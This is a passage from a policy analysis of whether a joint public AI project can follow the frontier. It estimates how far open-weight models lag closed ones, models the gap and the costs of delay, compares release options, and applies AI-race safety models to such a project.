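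A project with a fixed budget would fall further behind even as imitation got cheaper, because the leaders keep spending more. At the blueprint's growth rate of 2.4 times a year for leading training runs, the project would fall about five months further behind every year if efficiency improved threefold annually, and about two months if efficiency improved 60-fold. (This ignores cheaper chips, which would slow this somewhat.) The same falling costs would also help a developer secretly catching up under a treaty.

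### How far behind are today's followers?

No joint project follows the frontier closely enough to measure, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them built by private Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that between January 2023 and October 2025 they trailed closed models by an average of three months, or about seven points on its index. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or eight points, with a 90% interval of seven to eleven points.

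For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

That test is generous to open models because it can count a slightly lower score as a match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, but the uncertainty around the two scores overlaps so much that Epoch's test could count them as level. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. This also explains why Epoch found an average lag of four months but a gap of eight points, which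 should take more than six months to close at 15 points a year.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, though it considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

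*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The lag was four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

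| Measure | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| AISI's cyber tests | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| LessWrong analysis, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| LessWrong analysis, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

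The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train it on the answers. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. The LessWrong analysis also counts only the gaps that open models have already closed. It can show how long ago closed models scored as well as today's open models, but not when anyone will match today's best closed model.

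These lags are close to the best a joint project could expect, because each Chinese lab has a single management, an experienced team and years of practice at following the leading labs. The European public models ended up much further behind.

### A simple model of the gap

A small model shows when a follower's distance settles down. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the frontier gains g index points a year and the follower gains r points a year from its own research. The leaders keep h points of their lead hidden, so the follower can learn only from the rest. It closes this visible gap at a yearly rate k. If G is the whole gap, then

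yearly change in G = g − r − k × (G − h)

The further behind the follower is, the more it has to copy and the faster it catches up. The gap stops changing when the copying exactly offsets the leaders' faster research:

steady gap = h + (g − r) / k

With g = 15, r = 5, k = 2 and nothing hidden, the steady gap is (15 − 5)/2 = 5 points. The frontier covers 5 points in four months, so the follower stays four months behind. A k of 2 means if the frontier stood still and the follower kept up its initial pace of copying, it would close the gap in six months.

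| Situation | g | r | k | h | Steady gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open frontier | 15 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 points | 4 months |
| Faster frontier | 20 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7.5 points | 4.5 months |
| Faster and partly hidden frontier | 20 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12.5 points | 7.5 months |
| The same, with copying half as fast | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 points | 12 months |

A faster frontier alone adds only half a month to the lag. If the labs also hide 5 points of progress, which is three months of work at that speed, the lag grows by another three months. Secrecy therefore matters more than a moderately faster frontier for a follower that copies well.

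In the model, a latecomer could also move quickly toward its steady distance. With k = 2, a project that began 30 points behind an open frontier would be only about 8 points behind after a year. But few new projects could copy that fast. A project with k = 0.5 and r = 2 would settle 26 points, or almost two years, behind. That gap is closer to what public projects have managed.

Epoch's eight-point gap suggests that even established followers may be slower than in the example. If g is 15 and r is 5, a visible gap of eight points implies that k is 1.25. This is only a rough check, because nobody has measured r directly.

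### Why following could get harder

A follower needs to be able to see the frontier. Leicht expects that the United States may reserve its best systems for its own government and a few privileged buyers, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 briefly suggested it could. Followers then couldn't distil those systems or learn their capabilities by using them. In the model, h would rise and k would fall. Moving from the open frontier in the table's first row to the last row would triple the lag to a year.

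Leicht also thinks following is easier early in a paradigm, when a method is new and large gains still take few resources. This fits the LessWrong analysis, in which the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, soon after reasoning models appeared, and has grown since.

The more serious worry is that leading labs use their best systems in their own research. Leicht argues that if Anthropic's internal coding agents are much better than the ones it sells, the company will be better than anyone else at extending its lead. He adds in his 80,000 Hours interview with Reed (2026) that a joint project without American coding agents would fall further behind the longer the American labs used theirs.

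The model can include this effect if the frontier's speed depends on the size of the lead. Suppose that every point of lead adds c points a year to g. With nothing hidden, the steady gap becomes

steady gap = (g − r) / (k − c)

where g is now the leaders' speed without the extra help. With g = 15, r = 5 and k = 2, the gap is 5 points if c is 0, 10 points if c is 1 and 20 points if c is 1.5. When c reaches 2, the leaders pull away as fast as the follower can copy, and the gap never stops growing.

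Measuring the lag in months would hardly reveal compounding. With c at 1.5, the frontier moves at 45 points a year, so a 20-point gap is a lag of only about five months. A follower could truthfully report that it was still five months behind while its model became far weaker than the leaders' models. Anyone looking for compounding should therefore also track the gap in points.

Followers use AI in their research too, including agents that the leaders sell. If AI speeds up both groups' work equally, r rises in proportion to g and the lag in months stays the same. How much the leaders' advantage compounds depends on how much better their private tools are than the ones everyone else can get.

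### Did the gap compound in 2026?

The lag grew on one measure and shrank on another. Epoch's measure of the general lag rose from three months to four, and from seven points to eight, but the intervals are wide and changes this small could easily be noise. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, even though frontier models were improving rapidly.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 can support both views. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fable 5 was then less than six weeks old.

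AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. One test measured how far each model got in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 couldn't reach the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests distillation may be a reason. A model that learns from another's answers may do well on familiar kinds of task but still lack the skills for the hardest ones.

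Later measurements are closer to the long end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026). These results are hard to compare with AISI's because the tests were different. AISI warned that the narrower gap it had found did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

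The strongest evidence for compounding is METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, but that doesn't show how much followers sped up. The open-weight lags also can't isolate the effect of AI-assisted research, because a gap can widen for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. The evidence so far fits a gap of roughly four to ten months that may be widening slowly. It doesn't show followers falling far behind the frontier, though most of it concerns released models and would miss a growing lead in unreleased ones.

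### Leicht's dilemma

Before the suspension of Fable 5, Leicht recommended a shared fast follower. In *The Moonshot*, he argues instead that a follower helps little under either American policy. If the United States restricts access to the best systems, a follower can't learn enough about them to keep up, and its model will be too weak in a world where economic and military power depend on frontier AI. If access stays open, a country can import better models and spend the savings on using them well.

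The argument against a follower is strongest if American models stay freely available, and weaker if access could change. A government has to decide whether to build a lab years before it knows whether the United States will restrict access, and importing is cheaper only while it remains possible. Restrictions could also cover only some models or uses.

Leicht's claim that the follower would be too weak also assumes that a few months matter a lot. He told Reed that they might matter little for some research. If American AI finds a new material a few months before European AI does, but any factory needs 24 months to start making it, the head start helps little. He expects the benefit of a head start to grow as companies automate production and can build, test and improve products faster.

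### The blueprint's four objections

Abecassis and colleagues also reject fast-following as a substitute for a lab at the frontier, for four reasons.

One objection is that a project that follows the frontier depends on other developers' terms, because even downloadable models can have restrictive licences. Meta's licence for Llama, for instance, forbids most military uses. This is a good reason not to base a defence system on Llama, but the objection doesn't apply to a model that a joint project trains itself or builds on weights with a permissive licence.

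Their next objection is that governments may stop the release of powerful open-weight models because these models could help people make weapons. States have restricted nuclear technology and cryptography for similar reasons. Without new open-weight models, a follower would lose much of the material it learns from. This is probably the most serious of the four problems for a joint project, because spending a little more wouldn't solve it.

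They also expect a few leading companies to dominate the market, but that matters less to a publicly funded follower than to a private one.

Finally, they argue that following costs more than it appears to, because the follower needs continuous subsidies and its whole economy works with less efficient tools. AI that can match the best human researchers would widen the gap further. But the whole economy bears a cost only if members make everyone use the joint model. If companies can still buy the best import, the project costs its members only what they spend on it.

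### Insurance, bargaining power and private data

The best argument for a follower is that it insures its members against being cut off from imported models. They would have a reserve model, as well as a team and computers that they couldn't assemble quickly after a cut-off. Leicht's dilemma leaves out the value of this insurance against an uncertain future, because it compares the follower with the best import at a single moment.

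If the leaders cut off everything a follower could learn from, this insurance would give the follower's members only limited time to negotiate or find another supplier. Suppose the follower is 5 points behind at the cutoff. Without copying, and with g = 15 and r = 5, the gap grows by 10 points a year, so after a year the follower would be 15 points, or twelve months, behind. It would still be better off than a country with only a downloaded model and nobody to improve it, which would start 8 points behind and be 23 points, or about eighteen months, behind after a year.

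Governments can often protect their access to AI for less money than a joint project would require. Chatham House recommends that they reserve funds and agree on replacement suppliers in advance, use several open-weight models, and build independent systems only for critical areas such as defence. These measures cover a dispute with one supplier, but they fail if the United States restricts all its models and good open-weight releases also stop. A ban on open releases, the concern raised in the blueprint, would weaken a project that follows the frontier, but it would also remove the free alternative that makes such a project seem unnecessary.

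A joint project that follows the frontier could also make the United States less likely to cut off access to its models. Leicht (2025) points out in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that restricting access to frontier models achieves little if others can quickly reproduce them. A capable joint lab could reduce what the United States would gain from a cut-off, or help members negotiate a lower price for access. This works best when the project is close behind the frontier and can continue without American help. If a supplier could stop the project by withholding chips or coding agents, the threat to build a rival model wouldn't be very convincing.

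Chinese open-weight models already give middle powers some of this bargaining power for free. A joint project that follows the frontier labs adds most in areas such as defence, where members would refuse to use a Chinese model.

With private data, the follower may not have to trail in every field. Abecassis and colleagues note that the most expensive training data comes from experts who label examples, and that members could share this cost. They also expect some companies to contribute their own data in return for preferential access. Leicht accepts that a domestic follower would let its owners train models on data they don't want to share with a foreign company. If hospitals or manufacturers have data that no frontier lab can get, a joint model trained on it could beat stronger general models on hospital or manufacturing tasks.

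But a hospital can also train a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers without showing anyone its records. It needs a joint project that trails the frontier only if the available open models are too weak, their licences forbid the use, or its government doesn't trust them. The advantage of training on private data also shrinks when a task depends more on general reasoning than on specialised knowledge, because a much stronger general model may do better without that data.

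## How useful is a public model that is months behind?

A joint project could also serve countries that have no AI developers of their own and can't afford a share in one. Many people there can't pay for the best private models. For them, even a model well behind the frontier could be a big improvement on what they use today, which may be a free chatbot or nothing at all.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

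*International Institutions for Advanced AI* compares its proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. The Collaborative could develop its own models, but it could also buy access to models from frontier labs and pass it on at a lower price. If it bought access, its own research wouldn't have to keep pace with the labs.

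The paper gives several reasons why the market might serve some countries badly. Private models may not work well in their languages or reflect their values, and companies may charge more than people there can pay. Companies also restrict deep access to their models to prevent imitation, which rules out some useful applications.

More speculatively, the paper suggests that the Collaborative could offer access to its models as a reward to countries that accept international rules on AI. Its experts could also get a head start in studying the threats that other AI systems will soon pose. A project that trails the frontier can't provide that head start, though it could still supply cheap models to schools and clinics.

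According to the paper, access alone wouldn't be enough, so the Collaborative would also have to spend heavily on education, infrastructure and local businesses. The paper leaves open whether the whole effort would help people more than other development aid.

The European lab that the Centre for Future Generations proposed in 2024 would cost about $12 billion a year. At $20 a month, the same money would buy about 50 million people a subscription to a leading private model. They would depend on a foreign company, but they would get a better model immediately. A project whose only aim is wider access therefore needs a reason to build a model instead of buying access to one, such as languages that companies neglect or a serious risk of losing the imported model.

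### Other ways to share the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three things that rich countries and AI companies could share: the inputs to AI development, access to finished systems, and money. Money is the most flexible because the recipients can spend it on something other than AI. Inputs are often of little use separately, since a country that receives chips but has no engineers can't do much with them.

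They also consider whether benefit sharing is redundant. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and most of the world could use free models near the frontier. But using a good model heavily was still expensive. Feeding a million tokens into Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

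AI companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. Dennis and colleagues doubt they will cut prices much further, because some were losing money and customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount. Governments have done little so far. The US export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

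### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes the lab that Public AI has proposed for countries outside the United States and China. Canada, Japan, Germany and other middle powers would combine their existing efforts, such as Mistral and the national laboratories, in one "Public AI Company". It would share the cost of pre-training and sell access through a single API, which lets other software use a model. A partner in each country would adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres.

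A government could regulate its national partner like a water company. The partner would have to offer everyone affordable access, and in return it could earn a capped profit on its computers. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, want the base models to be free for anyone to use, so countries outside the group could benefit too.

Tan and colleagues don't think the company has to start at the frontier. They argue that open models are already good enough for ten people to build a first product on them in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. But they want the company to compete with the frontier labs eventually, because a persistent gap in performance discourages people from adopting open models, especially in business software.

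Tan and colleagues think Mistral has done well technically but has struggled to find consumers. In July 2025, by their figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% even in France. They also complain that most publicly funded models go unused, although the national labs' models have had some success in the public sector. A joint project that spent all its money on catching up could therefore still have few users.

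The Tony Blair Institute considers national projects to build open models from scratch an inefficient use of resources in many cases. It argues that the gains from automation tend to go to countries that build applications and have the businesses to absorb them. This argument is stronger against twenty national models than against one shared model, but it also suggests that a shared model would do little for a country with nobody to build on it.

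### The falling price of old capabilities

The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly once the frontier has passed it. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of reaching set scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900, but the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

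Some of the fall in prices may reflect competition between sellers as well as cheaper computing. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an analysis on LessWrong, found much smaller price falls among open-licence models. Any company can host those models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. A joint project that charged users at cost should probably plan for the slower rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also starts from open models and is the source of the threefold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier. Cheaper hardware lowers prices further.

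Prices per token can mislead, however, because reasoning models generate many more tokens before they answer. Epoch AI therefore also checked the cost of running whole benchmarks and, in a passage quoted by the blogger simianwords, reports that it fell about as fast as the price per token. Even where the two differed most, the extra tokens used up only a small part of the saving. For matching an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the whole test fell 200-fold.

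Gundlach and colleagues emphasise that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on models that cost more to run. Running a single benchmark with the best systems can cost thousands of dollars. The two findings are compatible because a fixed level of performance can get cheaper while the best available performance gets more expensive. A project that stays a year behind avoids the highest prices.

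### What a year's delay saves and costs

A benchmark's cost still leaves out the people who check a model's work. If they catch every mistake and the model tries again after each failure, then

cost per completed task = (model cost + checking cost) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an office uses AI to prepare case files. The frontier model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. A year later, a joint project offers the same capability for 11 cents per attempt, a ninefold fall in price, which is the slowest annual fall that Epoch AI found. By then, offices have started to give AI harder files. The joint model succeeds on 60% of these, while a new frontier model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds on 90%. All the figures except the ninefold fall are invented.

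| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed file if a check costs $2 | Cost per completed file if a check costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | $1.00 | 90% | $3.33 | $1.33 |
| Joint model, one year behind | $0.11 | 60% | $3.52 | $0.52 |

The older model costs 89 cents less per attempt. Where checkers are well paid, its extra failures make it slightly more expensive overall. Where wages are a tenth as high, it still costs less than half as much as the newer one. The lag can therefore save money in a poor country even if it doesn't in a rich one.

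Being behind matters more as tasks get longer. In April 2026, the leading model could manage tasks that take an expert 17 hours, while a model a year behind could manage tasks of about two and a half hours. That is enough for a letter or a lesson plan, but not for a large software project.

Even when an older model is better value, users gain from a joint project only if its model is cheaper, safer or better suited to them than a small private model or an open one.

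### Which uses tolerate a lag?

A lag does little harm when a model only has to be good enough for the job, but much more when the user is competing with someone who has a better model.

Translation is the best-supported example of a use for which a model can lag behind the frontier. EuroLLM-22B was about three years behind in general knowledge, yet no model in its developers' comparison translated the official EU languages better. That result is little evidence of how well a lagging model would translate Amharic or Quechua, for which developers have much less text to train on. But a public project could add something in those languages that the market neglects.

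A long lag probably matters little for tutoring too, because school subjects change slowly. EuroLLM-22B and Apertus solved school mathematics problems about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023. But a tutor also has to work out why a pupil is confused, which those tests didn't measure. There is even less evidence for routine administration. Dennis and colleagues recommend narrow applications for public services, health care and farming. That is encouraging for a project behind the frontier, but they don't compare older models with newer ones in these jobs.

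A lag of months is a much bigger problem in cyber defence, because attackers may have better models. In the tests on Google's Chrome browser, the open-weight Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading American models. A defender who relied on it could therefore miss weaknesses that an attacker with one of those American models would find.

Research projects vary in how much a lag matters. A laboratory racing a better-equipped rival to the same patent could lose it by being a month late. A public health institute that studies a local disease may have no rival, and an older model would still speed up its work. Trading is the clearest case of a use that can't tolerate lag, since a model earns nothing by spotting a mispriced share after everyone else has traded on it. However, this is an inference from how markets work, and no one seems to have measured what a few months' lag costs a trading firm.

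Sorting tasks this way may make a lagging model look more attractive than it is to users. Most people don't want one AI system for translation and another for difficult work. If a free version of ChatGPT can do both, they have little reason to try a public model that does only the first. This may partly explain why so many public models have few users. A ministry can choose a system for one purpose and run it for years, so a joint project behind the frontier will probably attract governments more easily than consumers.

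### What a better model would not fix

About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. Cutting a joint project's lag from a year to a month would not help these people. Many countries also lack a steady electricity supply, affordable devices and training in how to use them.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls free model weights "inert" by themselves, because somebody has to run and adapt the model before it is useful. At two bytes per parameter, Apertus-70B takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. A country that wants to use it needs its own data centre or a good connection to somebody else's.

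Very small models avoid part of the problem. At the same two bytes per parameter, India's 2.9-billion-parameter BharatGen text model would take up about 6 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop could run it without an internet connection. Such a model is much weaker than frontier models, but a village school that is offline can use it. A project would help that school more by shrinking an old model than by building a new one.

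Skills and data are also scarce. Dennis and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, because richer countries offered better jobs. They also mention an encouraging precedent for data, the AI company Cohere's Aya project, which collected public training data in dozens of underrepresented languages. A joint project could pay for more of this work even if its own models were far behind, and other developers could use the results.

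This strengthens the case for the other kinds of aid the Collaborative would compete with. Dennis and colleagues recommend that rich countries start with digital infrastructure, which is useful even to people who never use AI and carries few security risks. If they are right, a government with a fixed aid budget should probably pay for internet connections before a better model, at least where most people are still offline.

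### Open weights, hosted access or licensed copies

A joint project could publish a model's weights, keep the model on its own servers and let people use it over the internet, or license copies to approved operators such as the national partners in the Airbus plan. The table compares these options.

| Form of release | Who can use it | Can the project withdraw it? | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
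| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power, even offline | No | Highest: users can remove the safeguards unseen |
| Hosted access | Anyone online whom the project accepts | Yes, immediately | Lowest: the project can filter requests and block users |
| Licensed copies | Customers of an approved operator | Partly: it can stop updates, but the operator may keep its copy | Depends on the operator's security and honesty |

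Hosted access is safer because the supplier can withdraw a model, but it also means users can lose access, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could threaten to cut off a country's access to make it adopt certain policies. Open weights remove that threat, but nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous.

Shared ownership might solve this problem. The Collaborative is modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their normal supply. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international AI agency that would promote access and benefit sharing and check that countries follow safety rules. A joint project could borrow from both. It could host its model in several countries and suspend a user only after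 a vote of its members, on grounds published in advance. A vote would take longer than an order from one government. That would reassure users, but the delay could be a problem if a dangerous flaw were discovered suddenly.

Licensed copies suit countries that want control over sensitive data. But each copy is another target for thieves, and a stolen copy, like open weights, can't be recalled. If a project licensed its model to forty operators, a thief would need to breach only the least secure one.

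### When a year behind stops being safe

A model's lag behind the frontier is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. A model that can help someone break into a power station can do so even if a better model exists.

In spring 2024, a model a year behind the frontier was harmless by today's standards. Projecting METR's doubling time backwards suggests that the best models of spring 2023 could handle software tasks that take an expert about three minutes. By spring 2026, a model a year behind could handle tasks that take an expert roughly two and a half hours. A rule that allowed the release of any model at least a year old would have allowed both models to be released.

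If the frontier reaches a dangerous level of capability, a project that stays a fixed number of months behind will reach it that many months later. Britain's AI Security Institute saw a large jump in cyber skill in two closed models in April 2026. A project seven months behind in that skill would match them in November 2026, and one a year behind would do so in April 2027. To stay below that level permanently, a project would have to stop improving its model in that area, and its lag would then grow by a month every month.

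Falling prices add to the danger because they also let attackers make more attempts. A model that seemed safe because it usually failed can therefore become dangerous without getting any better. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain attack, and each attempt is independent. If the price falls ninefold in a year, an attacker with the same budget can make nine attempts instead of one, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 37%. If the price falls 40-fold, the chance is 87%.

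A joint project would therefore have to test what each model can do before deciding how to release it. Many uses that can tolerate a lag need translation models and other narrow tools. These raise fewer security concerns than general-purpose systems, so the project could publish their weights. It could keep a stronger general model on its own servers, where it could still block an attacker, but people without an internet connection would then have only the weaker models.

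## Is it safer for a joint project to stay behind?

Some people think a joint project should stay behind the frontier even if its members could afford to reach it. They argue that another leading developer would make the AI race more dangerous, because every lab would feel more pressure to cut corners on safety. They also argue that a project can do useful safety research with older or borrowed models. A government could accept either claim without the other.

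### Why racing makes AI less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the race as a game between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

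Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has 1.0, the runner-up has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth 0.4 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to stay in front. The pressure ends when the leader reaches 0.4, because the runner-up would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and both options are worth 0.2 to it. In general,

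leader's safety = lead over the runner-up / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 60%, although every team would prefer a safe outcome.

In the model, precautions only slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objects that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Where that is true, racing does less damage than the model predicts.

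### Adding a joint project

Now suppose governments add a joint project with the same enmity as the other teams.

| Joint project's capability | Winner | Winner's lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Private leader | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | Private leader | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.1 | Joint project | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.3 | Joint project | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

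At 0.5, the project changes nothing, because even without any precautions it couldn't reach the leader's score of 0.6. At 0.9, it becomes the new runner-up and halves the leader's lead. Overtaking the private leader makes the race safer only if the project's lead is larger than the one it replaced. In this model, a joint project is therefore most dangerous just behind or just ahead of the best private lab, which is where a project that aims for parity would be.

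A joint project might also care less about winning than a company does. Suppose the project at 0.9 has an enmity of only 0.1, while the leader keeps its safety at 0.4. The project could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would rather lose, because winning that way is worth less to it than the 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 it gets from letting the leader win. The leader can then ignore the project, but only if it believes the project would hold back. A safety institute might convince the leader of that. A project that governments founded to escape dependence on American companies would have more trouble convincing it, because the project's members mind if an American company wins.

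### Numbers, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking.

If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

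s = µ / (e × n)

again up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 2 and e at 1, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, and six would choose 0.33. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to two others in which teams know more, with µ at 2 throughout.

| What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams, enmity 1 | Risk with 5 teams, enmity 1 | Risk with 6 teams, enmity 1 | Risk with 6 teams, enmity 0.5 |
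|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 71% | 51% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 72% | 50% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams increases it if teams know everyone's capability, or no one's, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, provided capability matters enough. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

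The model is safest when teams lack information about capabilities, because a team that knows it has a close rival takes more risks. But the averages assume that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the strongest, which isn't true of a joint project that everyone knows is a year behind. The worked example with a capability of 0.5 is a better guide for such a project.

Staying behind is safer only if the leading labs know that the project is behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, when they deploy their systems. A joint project that kept its best models secret could worry the leading labs even if it were far behind, so it has a reason to let outsiders measure those models' capabilities.

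Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity between them. This supports a joint project that combines existing labs, but not a new European lab that competes with all of them. A legal monopoly would take the idea of merging furthest.

### Does the result survive in other models?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for luck. If Δ is the leader's advantage and σ is the uncertainty about the technology, then the leader's chance of winning when nobody races is

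P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning. The paper sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85. If σ is 0.15 (a value chosen here for illustration), racing raises a country's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 73%. If the country is already 0.6 ahead, racing raises its chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A leader with a distant rival therefore has only a very small reason to race.

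In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop, and the risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leader is. They assume that a firm gains at least as much from further progress when its rival is more advanced. A leader with a very weak rival therefore stops at about the same point as a monopolist would.

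Suppose the firms divide a prize according to a standard contest formula. The leader's proportional gain from another step then depends on the share its rival still holds. If the rival isn't advancing, the leader will accept ten times as much risk before stopping when the rival holds half the prize as when the rival holds 5%.

The two models differ on information, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can see each other stop, which mostly helps, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow. But if the firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can also tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Once the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. A joint project that was harmless while far behind could therefore become a problem if it kept going after the leaders wanted to stop.

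Another possible drawback of a trailing project is that it splits up the industry's resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. A joint project would buy chips from the same factories as the private labs and hire many of the same people, so it might add to this effect even without threatening the leader, though spending its share on safety research would counteract this.

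### Could a careful lab make others careful?

Advocates of a frontier project reply that it could improve the race by taking part. Chatham House reports that Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), sees an international institution as a way to do safer research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. The computer scientist Holger Hoos has described a CERN for AI as a "beacon" for talent. Cautious researchers who now work for companies might prefer to join such a project, and its precautions could become the standard that governments expect of everyone.

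*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a neutral coalition with powerful AI might also make a race between states less intense. Falling behind would matter less to a state that could rely on the coalition's technology. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to less enmity. But the technology would have to be good enough for states to rely on.

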